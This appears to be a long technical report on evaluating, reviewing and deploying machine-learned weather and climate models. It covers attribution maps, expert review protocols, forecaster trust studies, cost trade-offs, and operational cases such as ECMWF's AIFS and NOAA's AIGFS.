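Learned models can have identifiable parts too. Early FNO weather models became unstable in forecasts longer than ten days. Their developers traced the instability to the Fourier transform, a component that treats the Earth as a flat sheet with joined edges and so fails at the poles. They replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and the new model, SFNO, stayed stable for up to a year.

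Beucler and others gave a network a final layer that forces it to conserve energy and water. They trained it on SPCAM, the model that CBRAIN imitated, and compared it with an unconstrained network. The constrained network was less accurate in the training climate but more accurate in a climate 4°C warmer. In the warmer climate, the unconstrained network's violation of the conservation laws rose from about 460 to about 300,000 W² m⁻⁴, while the constrained network's stayed at practically zero. A third network, penalized during training for breaking the laws, also did well in the warmer climate. The built-in layer was therefore not necessary for accuracy, but it made the reason for the improvement easier to identify.

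O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that interactions between a climate model's parts can prevent this kind of tracing. Tracing is even harder in learned models, because most of what a network has learned lies outside designed parts such as the conservation layer. Nobody could identify the part of ACE2-ERA5 that made it warm the land in response to carbon dioxide rather than to the sea.

### Readable models and tests of behaviour

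If explanations added afterwards are unreliable, developers could instead build models that people can understand from the start, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019. In a passage that O'Loughlin and colleagues quote, she says that many explanation methods "compute useful summary statistics of predictions made by the original model" and do not faithfully explain it. Horinouchi and colleagues, for example, use a readable scheme that predicts whether a Pacific cyclone will strengthen rapidly by counting how many of twelve conditions fall within favourable ranges. A forecaster can see which conditions contributed to a storm's score.

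Readable models are worth trying wherever there are few inputs, and the success of linear pattern scaling in ClimateBench shows that they can outperform more complex ones. But twelve conditions cannot describe the whole atmosphere, and a readable model can still be wrong. Mamalakis and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the synthetic ocean problem. It was easy to inspect, but it explained only 65% of the variation, and its contributions correlated with the true ones at about 0.55, compared with 0.8 for the explained neural network.

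Others would put more weight on behavioural tests, such as the fixed-carbon-dioxide experiments on ACE2, than on either kind of explanation, because these tests don't require anyone to interpret a map or understand a component. Chen and colleagues offer a similar approach for cases where there is no adjoint for comparison. For a network that forecasts El Niño up to two years ahead, they checked whether its sensitivities were consistent from one event to another, whether they predicted the network's response to real changes in the input, and whether they matched known precursors of El Niño. The network passed all three checks. The last is the weakest, because a network that had found a new and genuine precursor would fail it.

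SFNO shows why no single approach is enough. Researchers used knowledge of its components to cure the instability at the poles, and its sensitivities for Xynthia looked physically reasonable. Neither approach revealed the built-in continents that Ullrich and colleagues found with an idealised test. But behavioural tests like theirs cover only the changes somebody thought of making, and they rarely show how to repair a fault.

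Behavioural tests should count most when deciding whether to use a model, because they measure the responses the user will rely on. Attribution maps are most useful earlier, for deciding which tests to run. Understanding how a model's components work matters most to developers who have to fix a failure and to reviewers who need to judge whether the fix will hold in new conditions.

### How a plausible map wins unearned trust

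A map that highlights the right place is persuasive because it resembles an expert's reasoning. Mamalakis and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies cats. A map that highlights the ears convinces people, but it does not prove that the network used them. They warn that judging maps by eye encourages researchers to pick the examples and methods that confirm what they already believe.

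The risk of finding a convincing map by accident grows quickly with the number of methods tried. Suppose each method has a 20% chance of producing such a map, independently of the others. A researcher who tries five methods and shows the best-looking map then has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of finding at least one. A survey by Krishna and colleagues, cited by O'Loughlin and colleagues, suggests that such choices are common. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, people either settled the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

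An explanation method can also find sensible patterns in a model that has learned nothing. MacMillan and Ouellette repeated their analysis on a version of GraphCast with random parameters, and its features still followed daily and seasonal cycles because the input weather data did. The trained model's features matched weather patterns much more closely, but without this control, the researchers could not have told how much of the structure came from training.

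An explanation can also identify the right location without showing whether the model responds correctly to conditions there. Suppose the authority's map highlights the moist air over the Atlantic, and a hydrologist reduces the humidity there by 10% in two models. The emulator's rainfall drops from 90 to 86 mm, while the physics-based model's drops from 90 to 75 mm. Both models use the moisture, so the map was correct. But the emulator responds far too weakly, which the hydrologist could learn only by changing the humidity.

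### Rules for use

1. Write down the question before making a map, including the output to explain and the reference to compare it with. For a flood forecast, the average weather for the date is usually a better reference than zero.
2. Use a gradient for questions about sensitivity and an attribution method for questions about contribution. Keep the signs, and avoid the α1β0 rule when opposing influences matter.
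3. Choose the methods and the dates in advance, and show every result. Include failed forecasts and unstable weather as well as successes.
4. Give all attribution methods the same reference. Count two methods as separate evidence only if they are mathematically different.
5. Repeat the analysis on a network with scrambled or random parameters. Discard any pattern that survives.
6. Ask the experts to write down what they expect before they see the map, and record where they were wrong.
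7. Change the highlighted inputs by a physically realistic amount and rerun the model. Make a similar change somewhere the map did not highlight, as a control.
8. Compare the size and direction of the response with an adjoint or a rerun of a physics-based model wherever one is available.
9. If inputs are strongly correlated, change them as a group. Do not treat a high score for one of them as evidence of a cause.
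10. Never accept a model because its map looks right. If a map looks wrong, find out whether the fault lies in the model, the method or the expectation before rejecting the model.

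## Organising the review by domain experts

A meteorologist or oceanographer reviewing a model's test results can notice faults that the scores weren't designed to detect, such as a storm with its heaviest rain on the wrong side. But experts disagree with each other, prefer what they are used to and sometimes work for the people who built the model. How reliable their verdict is therefore depends on who reviews the model, what they see and when they see it.

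### Who reviews the model, and with what power

The river authority could appoint four reviewers for its ten-day forecasts: a duty hydrologist who will use the emulator, a meteorologist who knows the region's winter storms, a machine-learning specialist who did not help build it, and the manager who decides when to lower the reservoir. The manager is included because standard evaluations take the forecaster's point of view, as Raeth and Ludwig (2025) point out in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*. The manager may be the only reviewer who knows that lowering the reservoir takes two days, which would make an accurate forecast one day ahead useless.

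The reviewers should meet before training to check the purpose statement and the data, before the final tests to agree on them, and again before the emulator enters service. Early contact with users also helps the developers. McGovern (2025), in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, recommends that forecasters tell developers at the start what a product must do and what they would like it to do, and that one or two of them give regular feedback throughout. However, a forecaster who has spent two years shaping a model has a stake in its success, so the authority should ask one hydrologist to advise the developers and another to review the result.

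Reviewers need the power to refuse a model for a stated use, and to withhold their verdict until the developers run a missing test. Otherwise the developers can treat a serious objection as a suggestion. A senior manager may still overrule the reviewers, but should explain why in a signed statement. Each reviewer should also sign a conclusion that they can personally defend. The *AI Position Statement* from ACM, an association of certified meteorologists, similarly allows expert witnesses to use machine-learning output in court testimony only if the final interpretation and conclusions are their own.

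### Five recommendations for independent evaluation

Ullrich and colleagues have proposed how to organise reviews across the field. Their five recommendations concern learned Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere together with the ocean, land and ice.

1. Build on the experience of climate modellers, and share their code, data and diagnostic software. Organised comparisons of physics-based models began in the 1980s and helped to improve them, and the software from that work can already score a learned model. Developers have acted on this recommendation, for example through AIMIP.
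2. Assemble a set of idealised and simplified tests. A complete model has too many interacting processes for reviewers to see whether its basic physics works. Researchers have run such tests on a few models. In 2024, though, Ullrich and colleagues knew of no learned Earth system model that let users change the mountains, which several standard tests require.
3. Study learned models alongside physics-based and simpler ones. Without observations of a much warmer climate, reviewers have to ask whether a learned model's response lies within the range of the others and find out why if it does not. Experiments with warmer seas have begun to do this.
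4. Develop an evaluation framework that scientists and users accept and can extend. Reviewers cannot compare results fairly unless the groups use the same measures and file formats and share their code and trained models. Weather forecasters now have a plan for this. According to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction*, the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project will evaluate learned and physics-based models on a shared global dataset and check their physical consistency and extremes as well as basic scores.
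5. Find a trusted independent party to run regular comparisons, so that developers cannot publish only the measures on which their own model does well. This is only partly in place. AIMIP is a shared comparison, but its public code repository, listed in DKRZ's *Introduction to AI Weather Models* (2026), belongs to the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes ACE2.

Developers can report selectively without being dishonest. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which one scores better on each of 20 independent measures. Each model then has a 99% chance of scoring better on at least five, and a table showing only those measures would look impressive.

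Publishing a fixed list of measures creates a different risk, which Ullrich and colleagues call "metric hacking": developers might tune a model to the list instead of making it better. They argue that nobody could optimise every measure at once, and that a model which came close would be more physically consistent anyway. This argument is more convincing for physics-based models than for learned ones, because a flexible network can match many measures of the past climate and still predict that land cools when the sea warms, as some of the AIMIP models do. WMO also notes that many developers train on the same scores that evaluators use. An independent party should therefore keep some test cases secret until the developers have submitted their models.

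### Displays that reveal what a score hides

An *error map* shows the model's average minus the observed average at each location. Reviewers should draw one for each season, because a model that is 2°C too warm in winter and 2°C too cold in summer has no error in its annual average. Random errors look speckled, whereas a fault usually appears as a patch of one colour with a recognisable shape, such as a strip along a coast or a blotch over a mountain range.

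*SAFE* (2025) applies the same principle to scores, breaking them down by parts of the Earth. *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right* (Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma, 2026) maps how well the best model at each location predicted the weather three days ahead. Skill was much lower for rainfall in the tropics than for temperature and wind at middle and high latitudes. The choice of reference data affected the model rankings more for rainfall and humidity than for temperature. A reviewer who finds a suspicious patch on a rainfall map should therefore redraw the map with a second reference. If the patch disappears, the error may be in the first reference.

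A *storm composite* is an average picture of many storms. Software finds each storm, cuts out the map around its centre and averages the cut-outs, so that accidental differences cancel and the common structure remains. A faulty composite might show a ring of strong wind that is too wide or too weak, or low pressure without the wind to match. Averaging storms of different sizes blurs them, so reviewers should look at some individual storms as well. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of roughly 200 storms from 2020 to 2025 in Pangu-Weather and Aurora, and notes that many earlier evaluations used only one or two storms. However, the researchers compared the storms with ERA5, whose own cyclones tend to be too weak.

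Software can also outline a weather feature in both the forecast and the reference, then compare the outlines. The *overlap* is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one, so a perfect forecast scores 1. Slides published by the National Academies on the Extreme Weather Bench, a public set of test cases, give results for one event on 27 December 2022.

| Forecast made | ECMWF physics-based: overlap, displacement | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
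|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the event | 0.40, 218 km | 0.40, 218 km | 0.40, 218 km |
| 1 day ahead | 0.37, 225 km | 0.49, 168 km | 0.50, 168 km |
| 4 days ahead | 0.28, 257 km | 0.35, 257 km | 0.44, 251 km |
| 7 days ahead | 0.15, 281 km | 0.33, 249 km | 0.01, 372 km |

Pangu-Weather had the best overlap four days ahead and missed almost completely at seven, which an average over all lead times would have hidden. In the first row, all three models overlapped poorly with the reference before any forecast error could develop, so much of the mismatch must come from the starting data, the reference or the way the software draws outlines.

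A *time series* should run past the end of the training period, with a line marking where training stopped. If the model follows the reference closely up to the line and departs from it afterwards, as cBottle-1.3 did with the winds high above the equator, it has probably memorised the record. Slow drift, sudden jumps and a curve much smoother than the reference are also signs of trouble. Reviewers can also line up the same kind of event from many years. Ullrich and colleagues cite research showing that the days before the year's hottest day tend to be dry, and that rain often follows once the heat has made the air unstable. Lining up those days could expose a model that has the right average rainfall and temperature but puts the rain before the heat.

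A *portrait plot* shows many models and measures at once. Each column is a model, each row is a measure in one season, and the colour of each cell gives the relative error:

(model's error − median error of all models) / median error of all models

If three models have errors of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, their cells show −0.17, 0 and +0.25. Blue cells are better than the median and red ones worse, so a single red cell in a blue column suggests a specific weakness, such as summer rainfall. Ullrich and colleagues drew such a plot for rainfall, temperature and wind to compare a version of ACE with physics-based climate models. The plot cannot show an error that all the models share, because tripling every error would leave the colours unchanged. Reviewers therefore also need the errors in ordinary units.

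Some faults do not show up in any of these displays. Lee (2025), in *Comparison of AI Weather Predictions and Traditional Numerical Weather Predictions*, found that AIFS gave sunlight only as six-hour totals, which are not yet suitable for forecasting solar power. A solar forecaster would quickly notice this problem, even if the totals were accurate.

### What forecasters ask to see

Much of the research on how forecasters judge learned models comes from AI2ES, a US institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography that the National Science Foundation funded in 2020. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters for about 90 minutes each. Each forecaster examined one of two prototypes. One predicted severe hail, and the other predicted whether storms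 would be rotating supercells, long lines or disorganised. The forecasters rated their trust in the prototype, read six pieces of information about it while thinking aloud, and then rated their trust again.

| Information | Trust rose | No effect | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores against observations | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Machine-learning technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| How the developers trained it | 11 | 2 | 1 |
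| Who the developers were | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with an official hail forecast (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Results with input from a different weather model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The interactive display raised the trust of all nine forecasters who tried it. They could follow the predicted storms from hour to hour and check whether the storms developed in a way that made meteorological sense. But the study did not measure whether the display helped anyone find an error.

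Almost everything the forecasters read made them trust the prototypes more, which should worry anyone organising a review. None of them saw a deliberately faulty product, so we cannot tell from the interviews whether one would have lowered their trust. The closest thing to such a test is in the last row of the table. The developers had trained the storm-type network on output from one weather model and then applied it to another. This is a reason for caution because the new input might be out-of-distribution, but only two forecasters trusted the network less, while four trusted it more.

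Before the interviews, the forecasters also rated 20 features of forecasting products. At least half said it was essential to know how a product scores, how it compares with others and when it fails, and to be able to check it against observations. They also wanted to know its inputs and to interact with it. Fewer than half thought it essential to know which information most influenced the model, for example from an attribution map.

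A good track record on paper did not fully convince the forecasters either. Their ratings rose from between 2 and 8 out of 10 to between 3.5 and 9, but nobody gave a 10. One forecaster went from 2 to 8 and still wanted to use the product personally before trusting it further. Another said that using it once or twice would not help because "it's got to be multiple cases". Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters build trust gradually, first by studying a product, then by trying it on past cases, and finally by watching it during real weather. A review panel that meets for one afternoon has time only to study the product.

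*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often attribute forecasters' hesitancy about machine learning to its opacity, but its interviews only partly support this explanation. One forecaster distrusted black boxes but wanted to see them in action as well as understand them. Another did not need to know how a model worked if it performed well.

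Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, combined these interviews with 13 others about coastal fog. Twelve of the 29 forecasters learned only at the end that the product they had reviewed used machine learning. None of the 12 thought less of it on finding out. Several cared mainly about its accuracy and usefulness, but one admitted to associating machine learning with "newer, better, shinier". Enthusiasm, like suspicion, can therefore distort a review. No forecaster in the study opposed machine learning, although Wirz and colleagues warn that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet.

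### A preference for realistic-looking maps

Each spring, forecasters and researchers test experimental tools at the US Hazardous Weather Testbed. In 2024 they rated seven-day forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2 alongside those from GFS, the US weather service's physics-based model. McGovern reports that GFS had the highest average rating, though GraphCast's was statistically similar. Participants chose GFS as best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast on four. Their ratings favoured GFS more often than objective scores did, probably because its maps had more realistic detail.

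The experts may have had this preference because average scores reward blurring, a real fault that the scores missed. But detail can also mislead experts. McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues (2022), in *NSF AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate*, warn that generative models can add small features that look extremely realistic but are not equally accurate, and so give forecasters too much confidence. Reviewers should rate separately whether a forecast looks like real weather and whether it puts the weather in the right place.

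The 2024 test may also have favoured GFS because participants compared every forecast with GFS's own analysis of the weather. NOAA (2025) describes a better design for the 2025 test. Participants judged five learned models that started from either GFS or ECMWF data, compared each with the matching analysis, and also rated both centres' physics-based forecasts. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the model from that of its starting data.

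### When experts disagree about what they see

A review also assumes that experts would recognise the same thing. In *Detection of atmospheric rivers with inline uncertainty quantification*, O'Brien, Risser and colleagues (2020) tested this with atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that carry much of the world's water vapour towards the poles and can cause floods. Scientists agree on a verbal description of them but not on a numerical definition. Eight atmospheric scientists looked at global maps from 2008 and 2009 and clicked on every atmospheric river they saw. The strictest marked a median of four per map and the most generous marked 11. The strict experts' rivers were generally among those the generous experts had marked, so they were looking at the same phenomenon.

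The team then measured how the disagreement affected a scientific result. They wrote a detection program with three adjustable settings: how moist the flow had to be compared with the rest of the map, how large an area it had to cover, and how much of the tropics to ignore. For each expert, they searched for settings θ that reproduced that expert's counts:

p(θ | N) ∝ p(θ) · Πᵢ Normal(Nᵢ | f(θ, Qᵢ), σ)

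Here Nᵢ is the expert's count for map Qᵢ, f is the program's count, and σ is the typical mismatch between them. Settings that bring the program's counts closer to the expert's are more probable. The search produced 1,024 plausible versions of the program. The team ran them on a reanalysis for 1980–2017 to examine whether El Niño winters have more atmospheric rivers worldwide.

Correlations between El Niño and the number of atmospheric rivers ranged from about −0.2 to +0.2, and differences between the experts accounted for almost half of that spread. Versions fitted to the two strictest experts mostly gave negative correlations, while those fitted to three of the more generous experts gave only positive ones. A team that had relied on one of those three would probably have reported that El Niño brings more atmospheric rivers. But a correlation of 0.2 over fewer than 40 winters could easily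 be chance, so the safer conclusion is that these data show no clear global link.

All eight experts were co-authors of the study, and they tested only one program design, so the true range of opinion may be wider. Other researchers' programs find between about 6 and 42 atmospheric rivers at a time, though some were never intended for global counts. A classifier trained on one expert's labels would reproduce that expert's definition of an atmospheric river.

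O'Brien and colleagues point out that additional experts might reach a consensus or might each bring another definition, and that averaging suppresses unusual views that could be right. They made a separate fit for each expert and kept all the results, which is a good approach for a review. If the verdict changes with the expert, the panel should report that instead of a compromise.

Simple percentages can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 forecast maps, and their verdicts match on 86. If they had accepted maps at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). *Cohen's kappa* measures the agreement beyond chance:

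κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The rejected maps matter most, and the reviewers agreed on only three of the 17 that at least one of them rejected.

### Conflicts of interest and written predictions

Developers know their model best, but they also benefit most from a favourable review. Acquaviva and colleagues observe that researchers usually need to improve a model's accuracy on a chosen dataset to publish a paper, but get little credit for careful documentation. They also warn that the companies now leading development of large weather models may limit access to information, which would leave outside reviewers dependent on the results those companies provide.

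People who write the tests can also have a stake in the results. Brightband, which is building its own learned forecasting system, leads work on the Extreme Weather Bench, and McGovern, who presented the benchmark, is an adviser to the company. She discloses this in her slides, the benchmark's code is public, and staff from ECMWF and Australia's weather service also contribute, all of which are sensible safeguards. A scientist who has spent a career on a physics-based model may have the opposite interest and be quick to find fault with its replacement.

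Written predictions help with all of these biases. Before the developers reveal any results, the authority's meteorologist might write that reducing the humidity upstream by 10% should cut the forecast rainfall by 10–20%, and that a cut of less than 5% would be grounds for refusal. If the emulator's forecast falls by only 4%, the meteorologist cannot easily decide afterwards that 4% is reasonable. The panel can also use the predictions to test the experts. If a reviewer expects the largest errors in the hills and the rain gauges show them in the valley, the panel should give that reviewer's other expectations less weight.

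### A one-page review protocol

1. **Panel.** Appoint at least two domain experts, a machine-learning specialist and someone who will make decisions with the output. Exclude anyone who helped build the model. Ask all members to declare their links to it and to its competitors.
2. **Purpose.** Copy the purpose statement to the top of the form. The verdict covers that use only.
3. **Tests.** Agree the measures, displays and pass marks with the developers before anyone runs the final tests. Keep some cases secret.
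4. **Predictions.** Have each reviewer write down privately what a good model should show and what result would justify refusal.
5. **Disguise.** Ask an organiser outside the panel to remove the models' names and mix in a physics-based forecast, a baseline model and a copy of the output with a planted fault.
6. **Individual review.** Have each reviewer work alone through the error maps, storm composites, time series and portrait plot, and record the place, date and size of every suspected fault.
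7. **Check on the reviewers.** Compare their findings and calculate their agreement. If most of them missed the planted fault, improve the displays or the panel and repeat the review.
8. **Discussion.** Reveal the names and compare the results with the predictions. Let the developers reply in writing. If the experts still disagree about a label or definition, repeat the analysis with each version.
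9. **Trial.** Let users run the model beside their present forecast through at least one relevant season, without acting on it, and log its failures. For long-range projections, use past cases and simulated climates instead.
10. **Verdict.** Choose "fit for this use", "fit within stated limits", "unfit" or "not enough evidence". Have each reviewer sign, and attach any dissent. Anyone who overrules the panel must sign a reason, and the authority should publish it with the verdict.

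## Deciding whether to use the model and monitoring it in service

A review panel can judge what a model is fit for, but someone responsible for the outcome has to decide whether to use it. For the river authority's ten-day forecasts, that person is the manager who lowers the reservoir. The manager needs to know how the emulator compares with the forecast now in use, what harm each kind of mistake would do, and how soon the staff would notice if the emulator went wrong.

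| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model alone | It passes every test for the use, and new observations soon reveal its errors | Tomorrow's temperature for a de-icing crew |
| Use it within limits | It passes up to a known point | Rainfall forecasts, but only below the heaviest storms tested |
| Use it beside a physics-based model | The two models have different weaknesses | A learned forecast of a cyclone's track with a physics-based forecast of its winds |
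| Refuse it | It fails a test that matters, or nobody can test it and a mistake would be costly and hard to reverse | Sizing culverts with an emulator that cools the land when the sea warms |

An organisation that runs two models side by side needs a written rule for when they disagree. Otherwise, a forecaster under pressure may pick the forecast that is easier to act on.

### Heat warnings under two models

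Suppose a city's health service compares two models on 1,000 past summer days, 20 of which were dangerously hot. Model A has an average error of 1.2°C and Model B one of 1.5°C, but A's forecasts are smoother and rarely reach the danger level. Each warning costs €200,000 for extra staff and cooling centres. Each dangerous day without a warning causes €2 million of harm that a warning would have prevented. If h is the number of dangerous days caught, f the number of false warnings and m the number of misses, then

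total cost = C(h + f) + L·m

where C is the cost of a warning and L the harm from a miss. All the figures are invented.

| Rule | Dangerous days caught | False warnings | Total cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Warn when Model A does | 12 | 4 | 19.2 |
| Warn when Model B does | 18 | 22 | 12.0 |
| Lower Model A's warning level by 1°C | 17 | 15 | 12.4 |
| Warn when either model does | 19 | 24 | 10.6 |

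Model B is worse on average than model A and gives more than five times as many false warnings, but it costs €7.2 million less. It stays cheaper as long as a miss costs more than four times as much as a warning. Lowering A's warning level removes nearly all of the difference, so the service should try this before rejecting A. It must choose the new level using data from other years, or the result will look better than it is. Running both models costs least if the second one costs less than €1.4 million to run over the period.

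This ranking could be wrong for two reasons. First, people may stop responding to warnings if more than half are false, as B's are. If B's warnings prevented only 80% of the harm they should, B would be no better than A. Second, the sample is small: B caught seven dangerous days that A missed, and A caught one that B missed. If the models were equally good and the days independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Hot days also come in runs, so two or three heatwaves may account for most of the difference.

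### How ECMWF introduced its learned models

ECMWF's first operational learned model, AIFS Single, went live in February 2025, according to the announcement that GeoGarage (2025) republished. It had run for some months as an experiment while ECMWF improved it with help from member states and users. An ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed in July 2025. ECMWF describes the learned and physics-based systems as complementary and still runs and develops both.

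ECMWF upgraded its physics-based forecasting system and its machine-learning ensemble, AIFS, together on 12 May 2026 because AIFS takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). When developers started the old ensemble from the new physics-based system's data, its forecasts got worse, so they fine-tuned a new version on experimental data from the new system. The forecasts had worsened without any change to the learned model, and a test that used only the old starting data would have missed the problem.

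Users had several chances to examine the new version. ECMWF's timetable (2026) lists an announcement in late January, webinars in February and March, and a trial phase of about one working month. However, ECMWF advised users to disregard test data from before 14 April, which left them four weeks to try the product. It also published scorecards comparing forecasts from the old and new starting data, but these covered only January to March 2026, so they don't measure how well the model performs in a northern summer. On the day of the upgrade, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Aurora, so anyone who used those forecasts for comparison now has to get them elsewhere.

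ECMWF publishes each model's faults. *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* includes blurring at scales below 1,000 kilometres, winds that are too weak around cyclones, occasional rain without cloud, and large, persistent errors in sunlight around the Horn of Africa. Faults that no longer apply stay on the list in grey because they still matter to anyone using archived forecasts. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* includes unphysical patterns beneath high mountains after about ten days, and a spread that is too wide for several variables. An ensemble with too wide a spread may give a 10% chance of flooding on days when the true chance is 4%, which can be as harmful as the errors caused by too narrow a spread.

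The newest model, AIFS-SUBS, is still experimental. It forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and ECMWF announced its real-time forecasts on 4 December 2026. Skill at this range depends on events that occur only a few times a year, so a single test year would contain too few of them. Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, reports that the developers therefore kept 2007–2011 out of training. The model matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth, with smaller systematic errors.

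### The US models and Hurricane Isaias

The US National Weather Service, part of the ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, launched three wholly or partly machine-learned forecasting systems on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). AIGFS, a version of GraphCast fine-tuned with US data, makes a single forecast. AIGEFS is a 31-member ensemble. HGEFS combines those members with the 31 members of GEFS, the service's physics-based ensemble.

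Two months earlier, NOAA staff had described the main weakness in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). They reported that AIGFS was somewhat worse than the physics-based model at forecasting cyclone intensity, though it was generally more skilful and forecast cyclone tracks better five to six days ahead. A 16-day forecast needed about 0.3% of the physics-based model's computing resources. NOAA disclosed the weakness in its press release when it launched AIGFS. Launching with this weakness was defensible because the physics-based model kept running. TechSpot reported that a spokesperson had told CBS News that the learned models supplement the existing ones and will not replace them.

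HGEFS shows that better average scores can come with worse forecasts of extremes. It beat both of its component ensembles on all major weather fields, but its hurricane intensity forecasts were worse than those of GEFS alone. In a hypothetical hurricane, if 12 of the 31 physics-based members predict a Category 4 storm and only one of the learned members does, the probability drops from 39% in GEFS to 21% in HGEFS. An emergency manager who evacuates at 30% would therefore evacuate if using GEFS but not if using HGEFS.

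The service added public verification pages for the three systems in June 2026, six months after launch (the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026)). Shi (2026) reports from the same verification system that AIGFS forecast large-scale pressure patterns significantly better than the physics-based model. On 27 July the service replaced AIGFS with a retrained version. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) credits the retraining with better forecasts of cyclone intensity and rainfall and with less blurring, but gives no figures. The service made the change during the Atlantic hurricane season, so forecasters had to learn how the new version behaved while they were using it.

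NOAA's *Change Log* describes the first version of the model, from December 2025, as already having the new loss function and as comparable to the physics-based model on intensity. NOAA's press release and July notice contradict this. Perhaps someone added later improvements to the wrong entry. A forecaster who relied on the log in the first half of 2026 could have trusted wind forecasts that the developers considered worse.

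The National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's cyclone model in its official forecasts in 2025. Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, was a good test of relying on more than one kind of model. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, whereas DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead. These figures are preliminary, concern only one storm, and come from HurriLab, a company whose founder had led the center's adoption of learned models. The center's director said in an interview for Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that DeepMind's model predicted intensity less well than the center's blended forecast. Without learned models, the center would have had worse guidance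 on where to evacuate, but relying on DeepMind's alone would have worsened its guidance on the wind.

### Errors that reached users

The clearest confirmed fault in an operational learned model is false rain in AIFS Single. At certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, the model could predict rain day after day under clear skies. The excess was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach about 25 mm. ECMWF traced it to a false relationship between soil moisture and rain, which the model had learned because training gave soil moisture too much weight. Developers cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model, and the false rain was gone from the version released in July 2025.

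The new version had about the same overall skill as the old one, so the usual scores could hardly have revealed the fault. Adding up a month of forecast rain at each grid point would have revealed it, because the bad points stand out as isolated spots. In a small catchment, three days with 25 mm of false rain each would add 75 mm to the forecast total, and 6 mm of real rain would then take it past the river authority's 80 mm threshold. The manager might empty part of the reservoir unnecessarily, at a cost of €400,000.

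Physical limits built into a network prevent a different kind of error. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that learned models can predict negative rainfall, and describes building bounds into the model instead of correcting its output afterwards. These bounds would not have prevented the false 25 mm of rain, because that amount is physically possible.

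A more widely reported incident involved an AI-generated map rather than a forecasting model. In early 2026 the weather service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map with invented towns, including "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’* quotes the service confirming that the office had used AI to create the base map. Staff deleted the post after two days. An earlier post from the Rapid City office had misspelled place names and carried the Google Gemini logo, but the service did not confirm how staff had made the image.

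Anyone who knew the area could have caught the invented towns, as could software that compared every label with an official list of place names. The service had lost hundreds of employees over the previous year, which may have left less time for such checks, though nobody has shown that this caused the mistake. The incident is not evidence against AIGFS or any other learned forecast model, but the communication researcher Claire Wardle told Mellen that mistakes in graphics could make people distrust quite different uses of AI.

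Physics-based models also have faults in service. In June 2026 the National Weather Service installed a bug fix in GEFS, which it announced in *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026). An organisation that plans to fall back on a physics-based model therefore needs to monitor that model too.

### How a model error can reach policy

Forecast errors become visible within days, but an error in a climate projection can pass through several organisations before anyone can notice it. For example, a research group publishes an emulator's output, and a climate service adds local detail and puts it on a public map. A consultant takes one number from the map, such as the heaviest daily rainfall expected in the 2060s, and an engineer or insurer puts that number into a formula. Each may drop the warnings that came with the data, and the engineer may not know that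 the number came from a machine-learning model.

Two cases show that doubtful numbers can get into official products, though neither shows that a government made a wrong decision because of them. The Global Carbon Budget uses ocean maps made with machine learning, and researchers have shown that these maps can exaggerate trends. Switzerland's official climate scenarios contain an unexplained distortion of warming in the Alps that came from a statistical correction rather than a neural network.

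Damage to adaptation plans and insurance from machine-learning climate models is still mostly hypothetical. Confirmed cases, such as a town building the wrong drains or an insurer charging the wrong price, are hard to find. This is only slightly reassuring, because few climate emulators are in practical use yet and a drain that is too small may not flood for decades.

The possible losses are easy to estimate. If a flood would cost an insurer €50 million, and an emulator that underestimates heavy rain puts its chance at 1% a year when the true chance is 2%, the insurer will calculate an expected loss of €500,000 a year instead of €1 million.

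| | Emulator's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | €0.5 million | €1 million |
| Chance of at least one such flood in 30 years | 26% | 45% |

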